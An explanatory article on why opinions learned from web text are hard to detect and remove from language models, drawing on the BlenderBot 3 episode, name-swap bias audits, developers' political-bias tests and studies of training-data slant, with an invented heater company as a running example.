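# Why opinions and sentiment learned from web text are hard to remove from language models

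## What does it mean for a language model to have an opinion?

Developers train large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on enormous collections of writing. Much of it comes from the public web, including news, encyclopedias, product reviews, forum threads and social media posts. This writing is full of judgements about people, companies, governments and policies, and a model learns some of them along with grammar and facts. A developer may want to remove those judgements, for example because the model will rate suppliers or answer questions about a living person. Removing them is hard, partly for technical reasons and partly because "the model has an opinion" can mean several different things.

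### BlenderBot 3

Meta, the owner of Facebook, put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online for adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, and users soon asked it about Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. It told the BBC that he had done "a terrible job at testifying before congress" and that his company "exploits people for money", Geo News (2022) reported. Sarah Jackson, a journalist at Business Insider, got opposite verdicts by changing a few words. The chatbot called him a great guy with business savvy when she asked "What are your thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?", but "too creepy and manipulative" when she asked "Do you have any thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?" In replies to other users, it variously called him a good businessman whose practices were sometimes unethical, a bad person, and its favourite billionaire.

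Working out where such answers come from takes some vocabulary.

### From web text to chatbot

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. BlenderBot 3 had a dictionary of 51,200 of them. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its dictionary comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it does this repeatedly on a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens that came next in the text get higher probabilities.

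Training a language model reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all tokens xₜ in the training text, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The formula treats facts and judgements the same way. If forum users keep writing that a company is greedy, the model must give "greedy" a fairly high probability in sentences about that company to predict their posts well.

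Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant, and may follow a question with more questions. The base model for the large version of BlenderBot 3 was OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that it was pretrained on roughly 180 billion tokens of text, including Reddit discussions.

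Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still trains on predicting the next token, but the text is now example answers for it to imitate. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. Others train the model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Meta combined SFT, a reward model and DPO for its later Llama 3.1 models, according to *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026).

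Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers usually leave some randomness in the picking, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities depend on all the text so far, so anything a developer or a search engine adds to that text can also change the answer.

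That last point matters for BlenderBot 3 because it searched the web. For each message, the model first determined whether to search. If so, it generated a query, the search engine Mojeek returned documents, and the model copied out a passage and used it to write a reply. It could also use notes from earlier in the conversation. A negative remark about Zuckerberg might therefore have come from Reddit threads in the pretraining text, from the chat examples in fine-tuning, or from a page the system had just fetched.

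Jackson checked the panel that displayed the inputs behind each message, and it listed material from Zuckerberg's Wikipedia page for both answers she received. Since the same page accompanied both the praise and the abuse, this counts a little against retrieval as the whole explanation. But the panel didn't show how the inputs affected the answers, and different passages of the page could have led to different judgements. Meta also ran two versions on the site, with 3 billion and 175 billion weights and different base models, so two users may have been talking to different systems. The case shows that a chatbot can produce harsh judgements of its own maker's chief executive, but not whether the sentiment was learned in training or retrieved.

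### A working definition

We don't need to settle whether BlenderBot 3 believed anything to ask whether Meta could have removed the tendency. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense: a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. To study removal, we can use an even weaker definition, in which an opinion is a stable tendency in a model's outputs to judge an entity (a named person, company, country or other organisation) favourably or unfavourably, or to take one side of an issue.

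Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured how stable models' opinions are in *IssueBench*. They had eight models, all current in late 2024, write essays, stories, poems and other texts about 212 political issues, using 1,000 prompt templates drawn from real users' requests and collecting five answers per prompt. A grading model then placed each answer on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. They counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue when at least half of its answers fell in the same class. All eight models met that threshold on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues, but this includes issues on which a model was consistently neutral. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a majority class on 180 issues, but that class was neutral on 69 of them, which leaves 111 issues on which it had an opinion in the ordinary sense.

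Wording is the main threat to any such measurement. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers to a well-known political questionnaire when they were not forced to choose from a list, and that paraphrasing the questions also changed the answers. Later results are more encouraging. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked for a judgement of the same post in five similar wordings, and four of the five answers usually agreed. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a harder test on nine models and 24 issues, varying the prompting method and, in some prompts, the language. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, a little over half. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and a model can have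 a firm opinion on one issue and almost none on another.

By this standard, the press reports are not enough to establish that BlenderBot 3 had an opinion of Zuckerberg. Of the six replies above, three are hostile, two are admiring and one is mixed, and users tend to post striking answers rather than dull ones.

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is toward an entity, while stance is consistent support for or opposition to a policy or claim. The two can differ, as when a model writes warmly about a politician but always argues against her tax plan. Both differ from a factual association, which is a learned link that one can check against a record, such as the link between Zuckerberg and his hearings in Congress. Real sentences tend to combine facts with opinions. The BBC's reply included a fact (he testified) and a judgment (he did it terribly) in a single clause.

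Some outputs look like opinions but belong to a character. *'He's too creepy'* (Chang) reports that BlenderBot 3 told a CNET reporter it was thinking of deleting its Facebook account because of trolls. In other conversations, the bot claimed to be a Christian and a plumber, according to *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022). The model had no account to delete. It was more likely continuing the chat as a human user might.

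Researchers sometimes deliberately ask a model to play a role. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave a panel of models 1,221 votes from the US Congress, told them to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, and treated the results as positions within that role. One way to tell a role from an opinion is to change the role and see which answers stay the same. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this with one-sentence identities such as "You are a philosopher." The identities barely changed the models' scores on an 18-item questionnaire about beliefs such as whether the world is good or safe. They changed answers to a broader worldview survey more, and the identity of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed those answers most. Some tendencies therefore persist across roles better than others, and the line between role and opinion is not sharp.

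### Where an opinion can show

A language model's opinions are most obvious in its answers to direct questions, but those answers are also the easiest for a developer to change. A model that declines to comment on a company may still treat that company's name differently when it scores a loan file or summarises a news story. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, detect this by changing only the name in a sentence whose wording already determines the correct label. They warn that answers to a political survey do not necessarily predict behaviour in such tasks. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), some models also voted differently on the same motion when the prompt attributed it to another party.

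A third place to look for an opinion is in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. Researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations alone. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for political leaning on the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B (a head is one of about a thousand small components that pass information between tokens). The best probe reached an accuracy of 0.90. The study then shifted the activations of the 256 most responsive heads in one ideological direction while the model answered a political questionnaire, and the answers shifted accordingly across all 11 paraphrases of the prompt. This second step is more important because it shows that changing those activations changes the answers, while a probe alone shows only that the information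 is present.

A probe can also mislead. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) points out that a model that only detects the word "rejected" could give the same signal as one that represents how bad the news is.

### Suppression and erasure

One remedy is to filter a model's replies, as BlenderBot 3 did. A separate classifier and a keyword list checked each reply before the user saw it, and if either flagged the reply, the bot changed the subject. Shuster and colleagues trained the classifier on toxic comments and hostile dialogues, so a merely unflattering view of a businessman could pass, as the bot's description of Mark Zuckerberg as "too creepy and manipulative" evidently did. If Meta had added Zuckerberg's name to the keyword list, users would have seen fewer insults, but the weights that produced them would not have changed.

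Suppressing an opinion makes it appear less often in a model's outputs, though whatever produces it may remain in the model. Erasing it means changing the weights so that nobody can draw the opinion out again by rewording the question, setting a different task or lightly retraining the model. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, can only suppress an opinion because it doesn't change the weights. xAI, for example, has repeatedly changed the system prompt for its chatbot Grok. Fine-tuning changes the weights but doesn't necessarily erase the opinion, since it may teach the model to give bland answers to the questions in the fine-tuning data and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

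Suppressing an opinion is often good enough. If people use the model only through a chat window, and the developer only wants to avoid embarrassment, whatever remains of the opinion in the weights may do little harm. It matters more when the model also ranks job applicants or suppliers, or when the developer publishes the weights and anyone can retrain them.

### A product recall

Tarnwick, an invented company that makes electric heaters, recalled 40,000 of them in 2019 because the thermostat could overheat. The recall is a fact on the public record, but "Tarnwick is careless" is a contestable opinion, since a firm that finds a fault and promptly recalls the product may be more careful than a rival that keeps quiet.

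Web text mixes facts with opinions about them. A news story reports that Tarnwick recalled its heaters, commenters call the company careless, and a forum post two years later says both in one sentence. Pretraining raises the probability of all these statements. Even if a developer deleted every sentence that calls Tarnwick careless, the model would still have learned from thousands of other recalls, many of them with angry commentary, and could use that general pattern to infer "careless" from "recalled its heaters". To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the fact of the recall as well, or weaken the link between recalls and carelessness for every company, including those that were careless.

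The activations don't cleanly separate opinion from fact either. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) shows that both a name and related entities can be recovered from the activations at the name's last token ("tower" in "Eiffel tower"). The activations for the name Tarnwick might likewise contain information about the recall before the prompt mentions any heater. A probe for negative sentiment about Tarnwick could then be detecting the topic of recalls. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this kind of mixture by writing pairs of texts about the same event, one positive and one negative, and measuring the difference between the model's representations of the two. For Tarnwick, one text might describe a quick recall and the other a grudging one. This method isolates the tone of a text about the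 recall, but it doesn't establish how much the bare fact of the recall should count against the company.

How much the Tarnwick heater recall should affect a model's answer depends on the question. If a model reads a report that Tarnwick's new fan passed every safety test, and rates the fan lower than it would rate the same fan under another company's name, the recall is affecting a judgement it shouldn't. But if a shopper asks about a second-hand Tarnwick heater from 2019, a model that leaves out the recall gives dangerous advice.

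## How can one tell whether an opinion has been removed?

Suppose a developer has tried to remove a model's low opinion of Tarnwick, the invented heater maker. To check whether it worked, the developer needs some idea of what the model should do instead. The usual answer is that it should be neutral, but that word has several meanings, and a model can be neutral in one sense and not in another.

### What counts as neutral?

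Take the question "Is Tarnwick a careless company?" Each of these answers is neutral on some definition.

| Meaning of "neutral" | What the model answers |
|---|---|
| Refusing | It doesn't judge companies. |
| Presenting several sides | Critics point to the 2019 recall of 40,000 heaters, while defenders reply that careful firms recall faulty products promptly. |
| Matching public opinion | Yes, if surveys show that most people think so. |
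| Matching the evidence | Probably not, if its products fail no more often than its competitors' do. |
| Treating all names alike | Whatever it would say about any other heater maker with the same record. |

These answers can conflict. One viral video might turn public opinion against Tarnwick without any change in how often its heaters fail. A model could treat all names alike and still call every heater maker careless. Refusing to answer is better for Tarnwick than for someone who owns a 2019 heater, even though it looks impartial.

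Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral in politics. A moderate view is still a political view, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully see the intentions behind it. They still think neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single response, a model can refuse, avoid the question with a related remark, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label a biased answer as biased. A whole system can treat users and topics uniformly, mirror each user's views, or come with a published account of its biases. The eighth is a market of many differently biased models, which might balance one another.

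Fisher and colleagues' list of approximations does not include matching public opinion or matching the evidence, although they do worry that presenting two sides equally can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. They rate each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to choose, and none passes on all five. Uniform treatment comes closest, failing only on the user's freedom because it rules out personalised answers. It is also fairly easy to test by changing a name and seeing whether the answer changes.

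Which model passes can depend on how the tester wants models to answer. Fisher and colleagues asked four models questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, and decided beforehand that the models should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly by this standard because it presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. A tester who wanted several viewpoints on everything would have ranked it above GPT-4o. Small differences between the models mean little, because GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and two people who checked a small sample found 75% agreement.

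### Asking the model directly

The obvious test is to ask the model for its opinions before and after the remedy. Many researchers have done this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had used it on language models by February 2024, and 10 of them told the model to pick one of the four answers.

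Without that instruction, the most compliant of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested, a version of Mistral 7B, gave usable answers to 75.8% of the statements, and three of the four GPT models gave none. The researchers then read 100 of the unusable answers. Of these, 95 included a disclaimer that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides of the statement, and only 6 were refusals. A forced choice therefore measures what a model does when the prompt rules out its usual response.

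How a model is forced to choose also matters. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose, but stopped complying when the user claimed they would lose their job if the models didn't choose. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" the statements, moved its position on the political map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

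Röttger and colleagues also asked for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on the same statements. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any statement, which suggests that many of the answers depended on the format.

These models all date from 2023, and newer ones may be steadier. Forced choices are useful for some purposes, such as comparing a base model with the chat model built from it, but they are a poor test of removal because a model can learn to decline survey questions and still mark down a supplier. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing the use that caused the concern and limiting any claim to that use. They also point out that no finite set of outputs can guarantee how a model will behave. This means a test can show that an opinion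 remains but can't prove that it has been removed.

### Changing only the name

A developer worried about supplier ratings can test them. The name-swap audit by Elbouanani and colleagues does something like this on a large scale. It starts with sentences in which X stands for the name. In one, customer reviews mention recurring defects in several of X's flagship products, and the model must rate the products' quality from poor to excellent. The wording is supposed to determine the rating, so the rating should be the same for every X.

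The researchers had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 such sentences for each of twelve tasks, four each for politicians, countries and companies. The company tasks covered financial risk, product quality, regulatory violations and sentiment. The researchers then inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies into the sentences. They ran the completed sentences through 16 open-weight models in English, Russian and Chinese, using four versions of the prompt, which produced 1.9 billion data points.

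For each sentence, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible label. Each label l has a weight w(l), for example 1 for negative, 2 for neutral and 3 for positive. The raw score of name e in sentence j is the average weight:

s(e, j) = Σₗ w(l) · p(l | sentence j with name e)

If a model gives "negative" a probability of 80% and "neutral" 20%, the raw score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

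Some sentences are harsher than others, so the researchers standardise the scores before combining them. They take the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the scores of all names in sentence j, and compute

δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μⱼ) / σⱼ

A name's bias score for a task is the average of δ over the task's sentences, and its overall score is the average of its task scores. A positive score means the models treat the name better than the average name.

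Invented sentences might not bring out the same associations as real ones, so Elbouanani and colleagues compared bias scores from real news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements with scores from invented sentences of the same kind. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and most were above 0.8, which is good evidence that the invented sentences do bring out the same associations.

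The wording may not always settle the label. Some tasks, for example, ask the model to distinguish "major" from "severe" violations, and reasonable people could disagree about that even without a company's name. When a sentence is ambiguous, the company's record may be legitimate evidence. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect something like knowledge of the world rather than unfairness.

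### How standardising can mislead

Suppose three heater makers appear in the same unflattering sentence, and we count negative as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1. Adding the same number to all three weights doesn't change δ. Tarnwick scores −0.90, and its two rivals score −0.80 and −0.70. The mean is −0.80, and the standard deviation is √((0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) / 3), or about 0.082. The standardised scores are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

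Tarnwick can score −1.22 even when the model would give its sentence the same label as its rivals' sentences. If the model divides its probability between "negative" and "neutral", it gives "negative" 90% for Tarnwick and 70% for the best-scoring rival, so it would label all three sentences negative. If the same companies scored −0.90, 0 and +0.90 in another sentence, they would probably get three different labels, but their standardised scores would still be −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

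Standardised scores can seriously mislead anyone testing a remedy. If fine-tuning shrank every gap between names to a tenth of its former size, the standardised scores would not change. Because standardising subtracts the average, it also can't distinguish a model that rates every company harshly from one that rates every company favourably. A developer who compares a model before and after a remedy should also look at the raw scores and at how often changing the name changes the label.

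### What the audit found

The table gives the main differences between groups. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 or more a large effect.

| Groups compared | Average scores | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Centrist and left-leaning politicians / right-wing and far-right politicians | +0.040 / −0.052 | 0.96 |
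| Female politicians / male politicians | +0.075 / −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Western countries / Global South countries | +0.277 / −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Western companies / Global South companies | +0.045 / −0.023 | 0.60 |
| Retail companies / other companies | +0.054 / −0.006 | 0.52 |

Pharmaceutical, property and defence companies averaged −0.044 (d = −0.41). Left and right politicians differ by only 0.092 on the standardised scale, but d is large because most politicians' averages lie very close together. The difference between the groups is reliable, but it doesn't show that a politician's affiliation often changes the label.

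Some individual names stand out much more. Donald Trump scored −0.87 and Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, +0.55. North Korea scored −1.26 and Sweden +0.62. Among companies, Google scored highest, at +0.82, and Venezuela's state oil company PDVSA lowest, at −0.59. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored −0.28, and Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that coverage of the 2011 disaster may be the reason. If so, this is a real case of the Tarnwick problem, in which a well-documented event affects judgements about unrelated matters.

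A name's score can also change sign from one task to another. Financial companies averaged +0.103 for the quality of their services but −0.139 for regulatory violations, and agricultural companies showed the reverse pattern. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on breaches of international law. A developer who tested only service quality would conclude that the models favour financial companies, and might adjust the models in the wrong direction for a compliance check.

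All this has little effect on the models' answers for most names. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels, and most names scored close to the average. North Korea's F1 score was 0.10 below the average, and that of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader whom the models treated favourably, was 0.03 below. Replacing every name with X made no significant difference to accuracy.

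Larger models showed stronger bias than smaller ones, with an average magnitude of 0.105 against 0.076 (d = 0.29). Prompts in English produced larger deviations (0.203) than prompts in Chinese (0.085) or Russian (0.088), but the same groups were favored in all three languages. The researchers report that Chinese entities scored lower in Chinese than in English, and Russian entities lower in Russian, though these effects were small and the paper prints the two pairs of averages in inconsistent order.

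Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow instructions, reduced the average magnitude from 0.432 to 0.346. The effect size was 0.086, which is negligible by the researchers' own standard. The paper also reports the same two averages for the variation between languages, so one of the pairs may be a mistake.

These magnitudes are also hard to interpret as the size of a model's bias, because standardising gives the names the same spread in every sentence, for every model. A lower average magnitude therefore mainly means that the names' ranking varies more from sentence to sentence, and the gaps in probability may not have shrunk. The finding that instruction tuning leaves the direction of the bias unchanged is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on comparing magnitudes.

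### Politicians in the news and companies in earnings reports

An earlier test avoids the problem with standardising by using only the labels. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the politician. For each sentence, they calculated the entropy of the labels, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels vary. If 90% of the names get "neutral" and 10% get "negative", the entropy is about 0.47 bits. A model that labelled every sentence neutral would also score zero, so one has to read this measure alongside accuracy.

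Every combination of model and language showed some inconsistency. The models again favoured left-leaning and centrist politicians over right-wing and far-right ones, and larger models again showed stronger bias. Standardising is unlikely to have created the pattern in the later audit, because this measure doesn't magnify tiny differences in probability.

The researchers then replaced each politician with a fictional one of the same gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Much of the original effect therefore came from what the models had learned about the real politicians. Women's names still scored slightly higher than men's (+0.03 against −0.01), and Russian and other non-Western names still scored lower. So replacing a real name can remove a bias about the person but leave one about the new name.

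One can also test for an opinion about a company by comparing a model's ratings of the same text with and without the company's name. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) did this in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*. They took about 10,000 passages on business performance from the earnings summaries of companies listed in Tokyo. Seven models rated each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the instructions and once without. The bias is the rating with the name minus the rating without it.

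Nakagawa and colleagues' counts show that naming the company changed the rating in about 33% of cases for GPT-3.5, 18% for GPT-4o and 3% for Qwen2-7B, a wider range than the roughly 10–20% they state. Qwen2-7B is a small model that gave usable pairs of ratings for fewer than 2,000 passages. Most changes were by a single point. Naming the company raised GPT-4o's rating nearly three times as often as it lowered it, but lowered Claude 3 Haiku's about five times as often as it raised it.

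It's hard to say how much of this is opinion. Nakagawa and colleagues don't report how often a model changes its rating when given the same prompt twice, so some of the changes may be noise. The sample passage in their paper also names the Nissan Group. Unless they masked such mentions, a model could often identify the company in the "nameless" version too, which would make the bias look smaller than it is.

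Even a small bias could matter if many investors relied on the same model. In a simple market that Nakagawa and colleagues analyse mathematically, an average bias β̂ among a share μ of investors moves the price of an asset by μβ̂/r, where r is the risk-free rate of return. If half the investors overestimate next period's price by 0.01, the asset's base price is 1 and r is 5%, the price rises by 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.1, or 10%, ignoring the terms for risk. Their data on actual share prices don't show whether anything like this happens, because the results differ in direction between models and few are statistically significant.

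### Developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published political-bias evaluations in autumn 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. Both companies were testing their own models and had reasons to want a good result.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Its test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. AINews reports that OpenAI paired each prompt with a reference answer that follows its Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The grading covers five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying their political slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one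 side, and refusing to engage with a political question.

OpenAI found that its models stayed nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. According to the summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is a share of all responses, including any about recipes or computer code, so it doesn't measure how often answers about politics are biased.

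Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI's claims about objectivity don't match what it measured, and that it left a key term undefined. The criticism has some merit, because dismissing users and amplifying their slant are faults in how a model treats the person it is talking to, and a model could avoid both while consistently favouring one party.

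Anthropic tests whether a model treats requests from opposite political sides equally. One pair, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic*, consists of a request to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law, strengthens healthcare and a request to argue that it weakens it. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* from Stephen's Lighthouse. The main score, even-handedness, reflects whether the two responses are equally detailed and engaged. Separate scores cover opposing perspectives and refusals. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

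Like a name swap, the design changes the side and checks whether the treatment stays the same. But someone has to judge whether two essays are equally good, and here Claude was the judge. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4, which had the lowest of those four scores, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral in tone but hadn't done what the prompt asked. Llama 4's score thus depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as fair treatment, which is the old disagreement about refusal and neutrality. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

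Outside researchers can ask users whether a model's answers seem biased. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. This method avoids relying on a developer to evaluate its own model, but it measures perceived bias, and readers can perceive an accurate answer as biased.

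These evaluations would not help Tarnwick much, because they cover only politics. MediaPost describes brand bias as a separate problem, in which models systematically prefer some brands because of the data they learned from. A developer who wants to know whether a model still marks down Tarnwick's new fan has to test for that separately, using the fan's safety report and a set of other companies' names.

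## Where do a model's opinions come from?

A developer whose tests show that a model underrates Tarnwick's new fan will want to know which stage of training is responsible, because that affects which remedy is likely to work. Some researchers trace models' opinions to the web text used in pretraining. Others find that base models are close to neutral and that opinions appear during post-training.

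### From word counts to judgements

Suppose the pretraining text contains the words "Tarnwick is" 100 times in forum posts and 100 times in news reports. This table shows invented counts of the word that comes next.

| Next word | Forum posts | News reports |
|---|---|---|
| careless | 60 | 2 |
| reliable | 20 | 3 |
| recalling | 10 | 75 |
| based | 10 | 20 |

Dividing each count by its column total gives the probabilities that predict this text best. The model should give "careless" a probability of 60% after text that reads like a forum post and 2% after text that reads like a news report. If the preceding text doesn't indicate the source, the best estimate is 62 out of 200, or 31%.

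Training pushes the model towards these numbers whether or not anyone wants it to have a view of Tarnwick. If the model matches the forum probabilities exactly, the average of −log p (natural log) over the 100 forum sentences is about 1.09. If it gave "careless" only 30% and moved the difference to "based", the average would rise to about 1.37. A higher average means worse predictions, so the training software would adjust the weights until "careless" became likely again.

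The counts measure how often people write something, not how often it is true. For example, someone whose Tarnwick heater has worked for six winters has little reason to post about it.

A real model uses the same weights for all its predictions instead of keeping a table like this, so what it learns from "Tarnwick is careless" also affects how likely it is to produce sentences that never occurred in training, such as "I'd think twice before buying a Tarnwick". For a company that people seldom mention, the model's predictions depend mostly on what people write about similar companies.

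In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found this effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web text. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the largest version gave "Trump" a probability of 99.0%, which is sensible for a news report. But it still gave "Trump" 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald".

The name also affected the tone of the text that followed. Shwartz and colleagues had several models complete sentences such as "Donald is a" and scored the endings with a sentiment classifier. In the medium-sized GPT-2, the endings for Donald had an average negativity of 0.629, about three and a half standard deviations above the mean for all names (0.350). The endings for Bernie and Hillary were also unusually negative. In the largest GPT-2, however, Alice had the most negative endings.

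The training text seemed to affect which surnames the models associated with a first name. Given a news-style opening and the first name of someone often in the US news, the largest GPT-2 supplied that person's surname 62% of the time. An earlier GPT model trained on fiction did so 7% of the time, and a model trained on Wikipedia did so 18% of the time. The Wikipedia model did better than any other on historical figures. Because the models also differed in size and design, Shwartz and colleagues attribute the differences only partly to the text.

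### How political is the training text?

Most developers of commercial models don't publish their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, since revised), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues studied three families of models whose data are public. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each text collection, leaving out code and mathematics, and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Documents with no political content counted as neutral.

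| Text collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 7B | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 7B | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 7B | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
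| DPO mix | Preference training of OLMo 3 7B | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

On average, 2.46% of the post-training documents leaned left or right, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining documents, but the political content in the post-training documents was more one-sided.

When Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles labelled by people, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. They also counted documents from known news outlets. In RefinedWeb, 1.34% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.22% from right-leaning ones. This check still depends partly on the classifier, although they call it classifier-free, because they counted only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right.

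A lopsided collection doesn't necessarily produce a lopsided model, so Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight policies, including a larger welfare state, tighter migration rules and stronger environmental protection. For the documents, they computed

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. Thirty supporting documents and ten opposing ones give a stance of 0.5. For the models, they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries and collected 2,160 answers per statement, varying the wording of both the statement and the instructions. This also gives a stance between −1 and 1 for each policy.

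Across seven pairings of a model with a text collection, the correlation between the model's stances and the text's averaged 0.88. For the OLMo base model, it was already 0.91 with one of its two pretraining collections and 0.92 with the other. For the model after SFT, it was 0.96. If post-training had created OLMo's political stances from nothing, we wouldn't expect the base model to show the same pattern.

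### What a correlation over eight policies can show

Each correlation is based on only eight points. For Pythia it was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The seven pairings also aren't independent, since five of them involve versions of OLMo.

A high correlation can also occur when a model's opinions are weak. Suppose the documents have a stance of +0.8 on four policies and −0.2 on four others, while the model has a stance of +0.1 on the first four and −0.1 on the rest. The correlation is exactly 1, although the model is almost indifferent to all eight. This matters for base models, whose answers are often inconsistent. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight policies.

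The correlation also can't easily show that a model got its opinions from its own training data. The stances of the four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon's answers would probably match the Pile almost as well as they match RefinedWeb, on which Falcon trained. Whatever makes English web text lean the same way across collections could also affect a model in other ways, such as through the people who write its fine-tuning examples.

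Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is an association and that changing the data might not change the model in proportion. Testing that requires changing the training text and measuring the effect on the model.

### State media in Chinese

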